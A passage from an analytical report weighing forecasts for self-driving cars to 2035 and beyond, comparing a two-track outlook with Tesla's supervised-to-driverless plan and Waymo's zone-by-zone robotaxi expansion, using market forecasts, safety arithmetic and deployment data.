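Both forecasts that give a figure for Level 2 put it above half, but not by enough to make the outcome certain. Industry opinion is more evenly split. In McKinsey's survey, 49% of the experts expected the mass market for private cars to centre on Level 2+ by 2035, while 39% expected Level 3 or higher.

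### What has happened since 2023

S&P Global Mobility's 2023 forecast has proved only partly right. At the time, Mercedes-Benz was leading the industry into Level 3, and Carlson expected many Level 2+ and Level 3 systems to arrive soon. In April 2026, S&P Global (2026) reported that carmakers were retreating from Level 3. BMW was dropping its system from the revised 7 Series, Mercedes was expected to do the same with the S-Class and EQS, and Stellantis had shelved its programme in 2025. The German systems had cost €6,000 to €7,000 and worked only in good weather on approved motorways, at speeds of up to 60 km/h until the limit was recently raised.

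BMW's newer supervised system allows hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, provided the driver keeps watching the road. It works at higher speeds and on more roads than the earlier system, and costs a fraction of the price. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German trade magazine Autohaus, calls the change a step back that counts as progress.

The retreat from Level 3 supports the two-track forecast because it leaves little between the supervised car and the robotaxi, but it may not last. Counterpoint Research expects Level 3 to regain momentum in the United States, where Ford and General Motors plan to introduce it this decade, and in China, where Changan and BAIC have joined official pilots. *China's L3 autonomous driving adoption tipped to top 35% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast that Level 3 will exceed a third of the Chinese market within four years, helped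 by cheaper sensors and better AI models.

If that happened, Level 2 could still have a majority worldwide, but a large group of drivers would be neither supervising nor riding as passengers, and "two tracks" would poorly describe the largest car market. S&P Global still expects Level 3 to grow more slowly than Level 2+ until 2030, partly because Level 3 makes the carmaker liable for the driving. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes carmakers concentrating on Level 2+ systems that mimic Level 3 while the companies build up data, revenue and regulatory groundwork. They may stay with these systems or later move to a higher level of automation.

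Robotaxi forecasts have moved the other way. Counterpoint Research forecasts 1.3 million sales in 2035, over 60% more than the ceiling S&P Global Mobility gave in 2023. The two companies use different models, so this is not a revision, but it does suggest that S&P's forecast was cautious. Fleets are still tiny. GlobalData, another market-research firm, thought they could pass 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, compared with about 90 million light vehicles sold each year.

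Even 1.3 million robotaxis would be only 1.4% of annual sales at that level. Their share of miles would be larger because each robotaxi drives more than a typical car. If 1.4% of all cars covered 60,000 miles a year and the rest covered 13,000, robotaxis would account for about 6% of the total. The share in 2035 would be lower, because most cars on the road would date from earlier years, when fewer robotaxis were sold, but 6% is close enough to a tenth to make the limit a meaningful test.

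Trucks could add to driverless mileage. The World Economic Forum expects nearly 30% of new American trucks for medium-distance trips between depots to be driverless by 2035. These trucks would keep to fixed highway routes, so they fit the lasting-mix forecast's claim about where driverless vehicles will operate better than its claim about miles.

### Three European scenarios to 2050

A forecast for 2035 is not enough to show that the mix will last. Duboz and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, modelled new-car registrations in the European Union and the United Kingdom to 2050 under slow, baseline and fast assumptions.

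They used the Bass model, a standard account from 1969 of how new products spread. It separates people who buy on their own initiative from people who copy earlier buyers:

new buyers in a year = pN + (q − p)A − qA²/N

Here A is the number who have already bought, N is the number who eventually will, p measures initiative and q measures imitation. For Level 4 in the baseline, N is 111 million cars and p is 0.002, which gives 222,000 buyers in the first year. With q at 0.335, each existing owner then brings in about a third of a new buyer a year, until the pool of remaining buyers starts to shrink.

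| Scenario and year | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 2035 | 15% | 79% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Baseline, 2035 | 0% | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| Fast, 2035 | 0% | 12% | 78% | 9% | 1% |
| Slow, 2050 | 0% | 21% | 63% | 16% | 0% |
| Baseline, 2050 | 0% | 1% | 29% | 64% | 6% |
| Fast, 2050 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 88% |

Level 2 has a clear majority of new cars in 2035 in the slow and baseline scenarios, but by 2050 it no longer has a majority in any of the three scenarios. In the baseline, Level 3 already accounts for 70% of new cars by 2040. This evidence suggests that the mix will last perhaps ten to fifteen years before private cars start to operate without a supervisor.

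The curves are weak evidence, however. There is little sales history for the higher levels, so Duboz and colleagues chose the year each level would enter the market and fitted the baseline to other people's forecasts, such as 8% for Level 3 in 2030. The model then fills in the years between. It also holds buyers' behaviour constant and leaves out changes in regulation and subsidies.

Seven of the twelve experts invited commented on a first draft in 2023. Four thought Level 2 would stay on the market longer than the draft projected, and Duboz and colleagues raised its share. Five thought Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050, but the revised baseline puts Level 5 at 6% of sales that year. The Level 3 figures predate the German retreat and now look high for 2030.

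### Who has an interest in the forecast

Nearly everyone who publishes these numbers has something to sell. Market-research firms offer the full versions to clients, and S&P Global's *Autonomy Level Sales Forecast* (2026), which runs to 2037, is a product for subscribers. Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey advise companies in the industry. Contributors to the World Economic Forum's white paper include executives from Volkswagen, Bosch, Google, Uber and the driverless-truck developers Aurora and Waabi. Duboz and colleagues had public funding, but five of their seven experts worked for companies that make vehicles or automation technology.

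It is hard to say which way commercial interests push the forecasts. A supplier of Level 2+ systems has reason to favor a forecast that Level 2+ will be the best way for carmakers to stand out for years to come, while a robotaxi developer looking for investors would prefer a bolder one. In the 2010s, commercial interests favored dates that turned out to be too early, so the caution of today's forecasts at least doesn't repeat that bias. But the forecasters interview the same companies and read one another's reports, so agreement among three forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

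### Whether the forecast only extends the present

A critic can fairly say that the forecasters are extrapolating from the current market. Duboz and colleagues found that studies from before 2019, when enthusiasm was high, gave earlier dates for driverless cars than later studies did. In 2023, when Level 3 cars were newly on sale, 52% of McKinsey's experts expected the mass market to move to Level 3 or higher, but two years later only 39% did. If opinion follows the news that closely, a few good years for driverless technology could reverse it again. Today's prices and regulations are also a poor guide to 2035 if AI improves quickly.

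The World Economic Forum ran a sensitivity analysis, changing one assumption at a time and recalculating Level 4's 4% share of new cars. Technological breakthroughs would raise the share the most, by 3.5 percentage points, but only to 7.5%. Favourable changes in trust, prices, regulation and the surrounding businesses would each add between half a point and two points. If all five changes happened and their effects simply added up, the share would be 12.5%.

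McKinsey's surveys of experts provide a second answer, because they show whether the expected dates are getting closer. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that these dates slipped by two to three years between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, so driverless cars got no nearer. Between 2023 and 2025, the expected year for large-scale robotaxi service worldwide moved from 2029 to 2030, which shortened the wait from six years to five. The expected year for private cars that drive themselves in cities moved from 2030 to 2032, so the wait stayed at seven years. This difference is consistent with the two-track forecast, since only the robotaxi date is getting closer.

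These answers are convincing for 2030, because carmakers plan models years ahead and regulators approve driverless services one area at a time. They are less convincing for 2035. The size of each effect in the sensitivity analysis is the analysts' own estimate, and the effects might multiply rather than add. A system that drove safely without detailed maps or lidar would lower the price, make new areas cheaper to enter, and give regulators a reason to move faster. The World Economic Forum concedes that a successful map-free system using only cameras could speed up adoption well beyond its projections. Some companies are already trying to build one by improving the supervised cars they sell today.

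## The case for one system that improves until no supervisor is needed

Tesla expects to make its supervised private cars driverless by improving Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its Level 2 system, until owners no longer have to watch the road. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that millions of Teslas already on the road would "with a software update become full self-driving cars", according to the transcript of the company's *Earnings call Q3 2025* (2025).

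If Musk is right, the two-track forecast is wrong about private cars. Level 2 would be a stage in developing a single product to Level 4, and the boundaries of today's robotaxi zones would matter little because the same software would already work outside them.

### From supervised car to driverless car, step by step

Tesla's cars use cameras and have no lidar. Musk argues that people drive with their eyes, so a car with cameras and good enough software should be able to drive too. In older driving software, engineers wrote separate programs to find objects, predict their movements and choose a path. In an *end-to-end* system, a neural network converts video into steering and speed commands. Tesla moved its city driving to this design in 2024. The network learns how to pass a parked lorry from recordings of people doing it, so engineers don't have to write a rule for it.

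A known weakness of imitation is that errors compound. When the network steers half a metre off a sensible line, the cameras record a scene that good drivers rarely produce. With few such examples to copy, the network makes a larger error and drifts further. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length of the drive. A driver's intervention supplies a missing example by showing what a person did from the position the software had steered the car into.

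Tesla's engineers have described the resulting cycle publicly since 2019. If a car heads for a lane closed by roadworks and its owner grabs the wheel, the car can save video of the seconds before and after, along with the owner's steering, and send it to Tesla. Engineers look for similar scenes from other cars, add good examples to the training data and retrain the network. They replay old failures to check that the network now avoids them, then try the new version on a small number of cars before sending it to the rest, whose drivers produce the next batch of interventions.

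Fleet size matters because useful events are rare. Tesla had 1.7 million paying FSD users in December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's shareholder meeting. If each drove 5,000 miles a year with the system, an event that happens once per million miles would occur about 8,500 times a year across the fleet. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis driving 50,000 miles each would encounter it 50 times.

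The plan also needs cheap hardware, because Tesla has to install it years before the cars can drive without supervision. A carmaker can afford to put cameras and a computer in every car and hope to earn the money back from subscriptions, but it could hardly do so with the more expensive equipment now typical of Level 4. Cheap hardware would also weaken the economic case for the two-track forecast.

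In the last step, Tesla would tell owners they may stop watching the road. That promise would require the car to respond safely when its automation fails or reaches its limits, without the driver's help, and Tesla would have to accept a role that its customers now fill. A software update can make this possible only if the car's existing computer, cameras, brakes and steering are good enough.

### The evidence in its favour

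FSD is available across a far larger area than any robotaxi service. Besides North America, it had approval in the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium by July 2026, and customers in those five countries had driven 31 million miles with it, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Finland and Italy followed in the autumn. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the change to German complaints that the old name was misleading. Signs, markings and driving habits differ between Texas and Lithuania, so a system that copes with both, even with a person correcting it, has learned something more general than the streets of one city.

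The software is also improving quickly. Tesla began sending version 15 to North American cars on 21 November 2026 and says it handles critical safety scenarios 25 times as well as the previous version. It more than doubled its computing power for AI training in Texas in the first half of the year. Customers seem to notice the progress, as subscriptions (including one-off purchases) rose from 0.95 million to 1.48 million in the year to June 2026.

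Tesla has taken the supervisor out of some of its cars, which is better evidence than either. Its camera-only robotaxis now carry the public through traffic in several cities without a person on board to correct them. Until recently, a sceptic could say that no camera-only car had done this.

Other companies have adopted similar methods. Wayve, a London firm, develops an end-to-end driving system for other companies' cars, and Nissan plans to use it from its 2027 financial year. Nvidia, the chipmaker, released a family of open driving models called Alpamayo in January 2026 and supplies driving software to Mercedes-Benz. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, has dropped lidar from its newer cars and announced plans in late 2025 for camera-based robotaxis. These choices are good evidence for learned driving but weaker evidence for the rest of Tesla's plan. Nissan intends to pair Wayve's software with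 lidar, and Nvidia runs a conventional safety system alongside its learned one. A robotaxi company could also use the same methods and still keep its cars inside a mapped zone.

### A decade of target dates

Tesla has promised driverless cars since 2016 and has missed nearly every date. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, says the company's standard answer for a decade has been "end of next year". The table leaves out many of Musk's looser remarks. Two of its entries come from accounts of Tesla's 2025 targets in BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) and VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*.

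| When | What Tesla or Musk promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | New cars have all the hardware for full self-driving, and one will cross the United States by itself by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then, and a computer it introduced in 2019 has proved too weak |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars |
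| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in Texas and California in 2025 | Owners still had to supervise in December 2026 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of 2025 | A year later, Tesla served a handful of cities |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin, and service in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas, by the end of 2025 | Tesla served seven areas in July 2026, one of them with safety drivers |
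| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk has financial reasons to be optimistic in public. His pay package depends partly on reaching a million robotaxis and ten million FSD subscriptions, and investors value Tesla largely on what it may earn from robotaxis and robots. The missed dates are a reason to discount the next one heavily, but they don't show that the method cannot work. His forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 was never realistic, but Tesla did start the driverless service it promised for Austin, though late and on a smaller scale.

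Tesla's latest target is closer than the previous one but more modest. In October 2024 owners had at most 15 months to wait, and in October 2026 they had at most eight or nine. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave the newer date on the company's earnings call. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Elluswamy described owners adding their cars to the robotaxi fleet that Tesla manages. The cars would drive unsupervised only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate. An owner in Austin could send the car out to earn fares across town but would still have to supervise it on a drive to Denver.

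### The robotaxi service and the Cybercab

By October 2026 Tesla was running robotaxis without supervisors on board in six metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas and Houston in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area it uses a safety driver in every car. California requires operators of anything above Level 2 to hold permits and report data, and Lambert says Tesla does not want to hand it over.

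Most of the zones cover small parts of their cities. When Tesla mapped the Miami zone in July, it covered mostly West Miami and a strip towards two neighbouring suburbs. Within the zones, the cars keep to low-speed routes, largely avoid highways and stay out of districts that are harder to drive in. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla is widening the Austin zone to include the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, and that the whole fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles.

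Tesla removed supervisors from its robotaxis gradually. In July 2026 it had counted 2.5 million paid robotaxi miles, but only 380,000 of these were without a safety monitor in the car. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) could still report only that the Austin cars appeared to be operating without supervisors. Tesla's count of unsupervised miles reached one million by 3 September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026), and nearly two million by 21 October.

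On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not tell whether this included supervised rides or testing, but the earlier figures suggest that it did. To add eight million unsupervised miles in six weeks, the fleet would have had to drive about 190,000 miles a day, nine times its pace in September and October. This is possible, since a busy taxi can manage the nearly 150 miles a day that each of 1,300 vehicles would have had to drive. But two million is the more cautious estimate of miles with no supervisor. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March.

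Tesla designed the Cybercab for this service. It has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody in it can take over. It joined the Austin service in September 2026, now also runs in Dallas, and is due in Miami on 10 December. Tesla opened sales on 13 November at $29,990, according to Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*. Buyers pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit and must take an "Autonomy Subscription" at $299 a month. Tesla's order page lists Austin for deliveries, and only customers the company selects can buy.

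The subscription makes cheap hardware look less decisive. The car's price includes the first month, but an owner would still pay about $17,600 in fees over five years, or roughly $8 per hour of use if the car covers 13,000 miles a year at 30 mph. That is more than the $10,000 of Level 4 equipment that seemed too expensive for a private car. *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Musk has said the fee is too high.

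An owner will also depend on Tesla when the car gets stuck. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that staff currently move stuck vehicles remotely, and that the software for owners to do it themselves is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). He expected to sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and more in 2027. A car can still be at Level 4 if a remote employee moves it after it has stopped safely by itself. But its owner has bought a managed service along with the car, which is quite different from the independent self-driving car that Tesla began advertising in 2016.

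### The cars that an update cannot free

At the same meeting, Musk conceded that the many owners whose cars have Hardware 3 (HW3), the computer Tesla introduced in 2019, will not get unsupervised driving. *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) reports that a controller fault leaves HW3 with only an eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of the current computer, AI4, instead of the third Tesla had expected.

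Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read stored data. The processor has to read a neural network's stored values again for each new set of images, so a computer with an eighth of the bandwidth can run a network about an eighth as large at the same speed, or the same network about an eighth as often. Better training can improve a small network's performance within this limit but cannot remove it.

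In April 2026 Tesla announced that it would upgrade these cars. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October the company was skipping a popular shareholder question on the subject. Tesla now offers a reduced, supervised system, version 14 Lite, which it made by *distillation*, or training a smaller network to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. Musk also said owners would get a discount or be able to transfer their FSD package to another car, but he gave no terms.

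Tesla sold well over two million cars with HW3, so Musk's claim about millions of cars awaiting an update was far too broad. The unsupervised Model Y robotaxis are better evidence for newer cars, although so far they cover only easy routes. Tesla expects its next chip, AI5, to be about ten times as powerful as AI4 and to reach volume production in the second quarter of 2027. If unsupervised driving on all roads needs that much computing power, today's buyers will have the same problem as HW3 owners.

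### Do fewer interventions mean the supervisor can go?

Followers of FSD often measure its progress in miles per intervention, the average distance a car travels before its driver takes over. The measure is appealing because if it keeps rising, the driver will eventually have almost nothing to do.

But drivers take over for many reasons, from avoiding a crash to getting past a slow lorry. Suppose they intervene once every 100 miles, and one intervention in 20 prevents a crash. If an update fixed only the hesitations and wrong turns behind the other 19, the average distance between interventions would rise to 2,000 miles. The measure would improve twentyfold, but without a driver the car would crash as often as before.

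The count also omits failures that nobody corrects. Lambert (2026), in *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, covered an owner's report from August 2026 that a Tesla with version 14.1 Lite had driven over a log at 32 mph without stopping. If the owner never touched the controls, that trip would count as free of interventions. Drivers who come to trust the system may watch less closely and miss more of its mistakes, and this worse supervision would raise the average.

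Other errors make the system look worse than it is. For example, a nervous driver may brake for a pedestrian the software was about to avoid. Drivers also choose where to use the system. Some may switch it off before every snowy hill, which keeps difficult miles out of the record, and others may add difficult miles by testing it on the worst junction in town. The average can therefore change because the drivers or roads have changed, even if the software has not.

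Tesla's best reply is that it has video as well as the raw count, so its engineers can separate dangerous failures from matters of taste and simulate what the car would have done if the driver had waited. Its fleet is also so large that customers run into even rare failures often enough for engineers to study them.

This is a real advantage, provided that the cars or drivers flag the right events and the simulation correctly predicts how other road users would react. Tesla's figure for version 15 at least concerns safety scenarios rather than all interventions. But we can't tell whether a 25-fold improvement is enough without knowing the starting rate. If the cars started at one dangerous failure every 2,000 miles, they would improve to one every 50,000, which is far too many for a driverless fleet. If they started at one every 200,000 miles, they would improve to one every five million,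 which might be good enough. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) includes a driver's account of a car on version 14.3.7 that failed to stop at an active railway crossing. That failure is alarming, but we can't calculate a rate from single incidents like this without knowing how many crossings other cars handled correctly.

Tesla can also point to its robotaxis, whose unsupervised miles are much better evidence than supervised ones because no driver is there to catch a failure. Musk told shareholders he knew of "zero injuries" in the service. If that is right, and if all 10 million miles were unsupervised, we can be 95% confident that the cars injure someone less than once every 3.3 million miles. If only two million were unsupervised, that figure falls to once every 670,000 miles. Either result applies to the slow routes that Tesla picked, and is little evidence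 of how safe the cars would be on a motorway at night.

### A general system, launched zone by zone

Before the Austin launch, Musk called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's expansion from city to city. Tesla is now expanding that way too. Lars Moravy, its head of vehicle engineering, told investors in July 2026 that regulation differs between cities. A cautious company might also launch in only a few places with a system that could already drive in more, since one bad crash could set back the whole programme.

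Tesla's expansion gives this defence some support. The company went from about a dozen supervised cars to more than 1,300 vehicles in 18 months, and opened three Florida areas in a single month. A system that needed years of engineering for each city could not have done that. Kothari finds Tesla's early growth substantially faster than Waymo's. Waymo took ten years to cover its first 10 million miles, though it spent much of that decade inventing methods that later companies could learn from.

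However, regulation doesn't explain the shape of the zones. Texas and Florida place few restrictions on driverless cars, yet Tesla's robotaxis mostly avoid highways there too, while supervised Teslas use those highways every day. Tesla evidently thinks that a person in the driver's seat is still useful on those roads, or that it cannot yet run a service on them. The difference between where Teslas drive with a supervisor and where they drive without one is a better measure of the plan's progress than any count of interventions.

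Tesla is also dropping some of its opposition to maps. Musk used to call driving systems that depend on them brittle, but in October 2026 Elluswamy said Tesla was building its own maps from what its cars learn, to help with speed limits, parking and routes. Lambert (2026) argues in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* that this makes Tesla's approach much the same as Waymo's. That goes too far, because a car that only parks badly without a map can still drive on unmapped streets, and if the fleet updates the map automatically, a new city may need little extra work. But if the car needs the map to drive safely, Lambert is right, and the areas where the system drives under supervision will be a poor guide to where it can drive without a supervisor.

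For now, the zones fit the two-track forecast better than Tesla's. They would start to look like a first step if Tesla opened new areas within weeks, with little local testing, and included the highways and difficult districts it now avoids. A customer's car driving unsupervised on ordinary roads far from any robotaxi zone would be much stronger evidence for Tesla's forecast. Tesla could meet its target for the second quarter of 2027 exactly as Elluswamy described without contradicting any of the four parts of the two-track forecast, because the owners' cars would remain inside the robotaxi zones. Tesla would then have to spread driverless travel much as Waymo does, by enlarging the zones and joining them up.

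## The case for driverless fleets that expand until their limits hardly matter

Waymo's plan is to start without a human driver, in an area small enough for the software to manage alone, and then expand the area. If it expands far enough, most trips will begin and end inside it, and few passengers will notice the limit. The company began as Google's self-driving car project, which adopted this order after trying the opposite.

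### Google's abandoned highway assistant

In the autumn of 2012, Google asked employees from outside the project to test its software on their way to work. The volunteers drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged by hand, settled into one lane and switched on the system, which would now be classed as Level 2. They had signed forms promising to watch the road all the time, and they knew Google was filming them.

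Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), a post from when the project still belonged to Google, reports that the volunteers liked the technology. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after her commute. But one man, at 65 mph, turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said at the 2019 Frankfurt motor show that Google had shut down its driver-assistance product after an employee fell asleep at about 55 mph, Business Insider reported. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* quotes the speech, in which Krafcik dated the change of plan to 2013. Krafcik concluded that the better a driver-assistance system becomes, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

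That lesson directly challenges Tesla's plan. In the hypothetical car that needs help once every 1,000 miles, a driver who catches 99% of failures would miss one every 100,000 miles. If engineers made the software ten times better but the driver, with much less to do, caught only 90% of failures, the driver would still miss one every 100,000 miles, so the drive would be more restful but no safer.

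The trial is weak evidence. Google didn't say how many volunteers took part or how often their attention lapsed, and it was explaining a decision it had already made. It had considered features to keep drivers engaged, but the post doesn't describe testing any, so a carmaker could reply that Google gave up too early. Still, these drivers had more reason to pay attention than most car owners do, because they had promised in writing to do so and knew they were on camera.

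Another of Google's reasons, independent of the trial, was that a car that needs a supervisor is no use to someone who cannot drive.

### Carrying one driver from city to city

Waymo uses the same combination of software, sensors and computers, which it calls the Waymo Driver, in every city. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the company was bringing it to Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Engineers compare the car's performance in the new city with a proven baseline and look for local peculiarities. If they find one, such as an unfamiliar layout of traffic signals, they refine the software, test the change in simulation and on the road, and include it in a regular release. Waymo says it finds fewer of these peculiarities with each new city.

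People drive the cars at first. In Germany, for example, Waymo planned to start by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The system has to pass a formal safety review before the specialists leave the car, and Waymo has published its acceptance criteria for that review.

The great advantage of using the same driving system everywhere is that evidence from one city can count in the next. If a company had to drive three million miles without a failure to show a rate below one per million miles, repeating that in each of 15 cities would take 45 million miles. But suppose 95% of the driving in a new city resembles driving the company already knows, where its cars fail once every two million miles. The cars could then fail as often as once every 95,000 miles on the unfamiliar 5%, and the overall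 rate would still not exceed one per million. About 290,000 failure-free test miles in the unfamiliar conditions would be enough to show that they fail less often than that.

It would take 5.7 million miles of ordinary driving around the city to collect that many unfamiliar ones. So the company has to send its test cars to unfamiliar junctions on purpose, or rebuild them in simulation, and it has to know which ones are unfamiliar. If engineers wrongly classify a junction as familiar, the evidence from Phoenix doesn't apply to it. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers, which runs to the end of June 2026, covers only Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. For Tampa or Denver, the case for safety still depends mostly on how well the old evidence transfers.

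Waymo admits riders in stages, as it did in San Diego. On 8 July 2026 the company announced in *From the road* (2026) that its cars would soon drive there with nobody behind the wheel, at first for employees only. Public service began on 1 September, less than three weeks after California's final approval. On 14 October Waymo opened the service to anyone with the app, and two weeks later it extended the service area north to La Jolla. Waymo moved through these stages much faster than the state moved through its approvals.

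Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said that going from the first mapping to paid rides can take just months. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), the process takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

New vehicles go through similar stages, because a taller body or different brakes change what the sensors see and how the car stops. Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that Waymo's Ojai van became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August. Waymo began driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 autonomously in July with a specialist on board. The company needs several models to expand its fleet much, since relying on a single supplier could delay the whole expansion.

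### Fifteen cities and half a million rides a week

In February 2026 Waymo served six metropolitan areas. At the end of October it served 15 American cities and listed 15 more as "up next", according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

Other counts differ, mostly because they were made on different dates or treat San José differently. Quartz (2026) reported a list of 11 cities in July. Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened on 1 September, bringing the total to 14, and *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) gave that number the same day. Las Vegas had joined by late October, making 15. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gave 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September, apparently by mistake, since the accompanying table lists 14. Herger also reached 15, but by counting San José separately from San Francisco, which would make the current total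 16.

The table gives the fleets and service areas on 1 September, from figures that Herger took from Bloomberg.

| Area | Robotaxis | Service area, square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 |
| Miami | Over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 60 |
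| Dallas, Orlando, Houston, San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | Dozens to 100 each | 50 to 60 each |

About two-thirds of the cars work in the first three areas, so most of the 15 cities still have small operations. The Las Vegas service area covers only 24 square miles. In late October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five of its existing markets, an area about the size of Tesla's Houston zone (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). With that addition and Las Vegas, the service areas total nearly 1,900 square miles, about 0.05% of the land in the United States.

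Waymo is less open about rides. It announced 500,000 paid rides a week in late March 2026, and a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Herger estimated about four million a month, nearly twice the official figure, by scaling up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area. That starting number looks too high, because state data reported by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show about 288,000 rides a week across all of California in July and August, or under 1.3 million a month.

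A better estimate from the same data is about 650,000 rides a week nationally. Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, with a little over half of its cars there. The estimate assumes that its cars elsewhere were equally busy. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000 and considers Mawakana's target of a million a week by the end of 2026 very unlikely.

### Plans abroad, and the difference between a fleet and a private car

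At the end of October, Waymo served the public only in the United States. The company has named London and Tokyo as its first foreign cities, plans to launch in Germany and the Madrid region, and hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028. Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers in London before Waymo. Their service opened in September 2026, but with a human ready to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

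On 30 October, Toyota (2026) announced a plan to build the electric bZ4X and fit it with Waymo's equipment at its Takaoka plant. Tests of the fleet are due to start in Japan in 2027, with Britain and other Waymo markets to follow in later years. The cars will be Level 4 taxis and will not be sold to private buyers.

The partnership's plans for private cars are separate and much vaguer. When Waymo (2025) announced the preliminary agreement with Toyota, it distinguished a new vehicle platform from work on "personally owned vehicles". Eighteen months later, the companies have named a model, a factory and a starting year for the fleet, but they say only that they will "continue to explore" technology for private Toyotas.

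A private car with Waymo's system would still matter a great deal to the forecast. It would reach its owner as a Level 4 car, needing no human supervision inside a set boundary from the start. Tesla's latest target for its customers' cars looks much the same, so the two companies could end up selling similar products, even though Waymo started with driverless cars in limited areas and Tesla with driver assistance on most roads.

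### Other companies on the same path

Waymo is the largest American operator of driverless cars, but other companies with different engineers, vehicles and regulators have also removed the driver in limited areas and expanded from there.

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week for its Apollo Go service at the end of October 2025, a rate that Waymo had reached that April. Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. It was already charging for driverless rides in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide, also Chinese, began commercial driverless service in Abu Dhabi through Uber's app in November 2025.

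Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed a vehicle with no steering wheel and with seats that face each other. It opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and began admitting riders in San Francisco two months later.

Aurora applies the idea to freight, where a domain can be a single road and the company expands it by adding another. Its trucks began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. In May, at the truck manufacturer's request, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat, although the observer did not drive. By October the trucks had covered 100,000 driverless miles, and Aurora then added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso.

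Expansion can also end abruptly. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was expanding to several cities in October 2023 when one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. The other companies' progress shows that the method does not depend on Waymo's particular technology, but a single serious incident could cause any of them a similar setback.

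### Will the limits still matter in 2035?

In both the two-track forecast and the Waymo view, driverless cars now work only in approved places, and the number of those places will grow. The two views differ on how much everyday travel will fall within those places in ten years.

A small service area usually serves fewer trips than its size on a map suggests, because a trip must both start and end inside it. If people traveled at random between the places they visit in a region, an area containing a share s of those places could serve s² of the trips. An area with half of the places could serve a quarter of the trips, and one with 90% could serve 81%. Real trips are mostly short and local, so the true share is higher, but the first few expansions still add fewer trips than they appear to.

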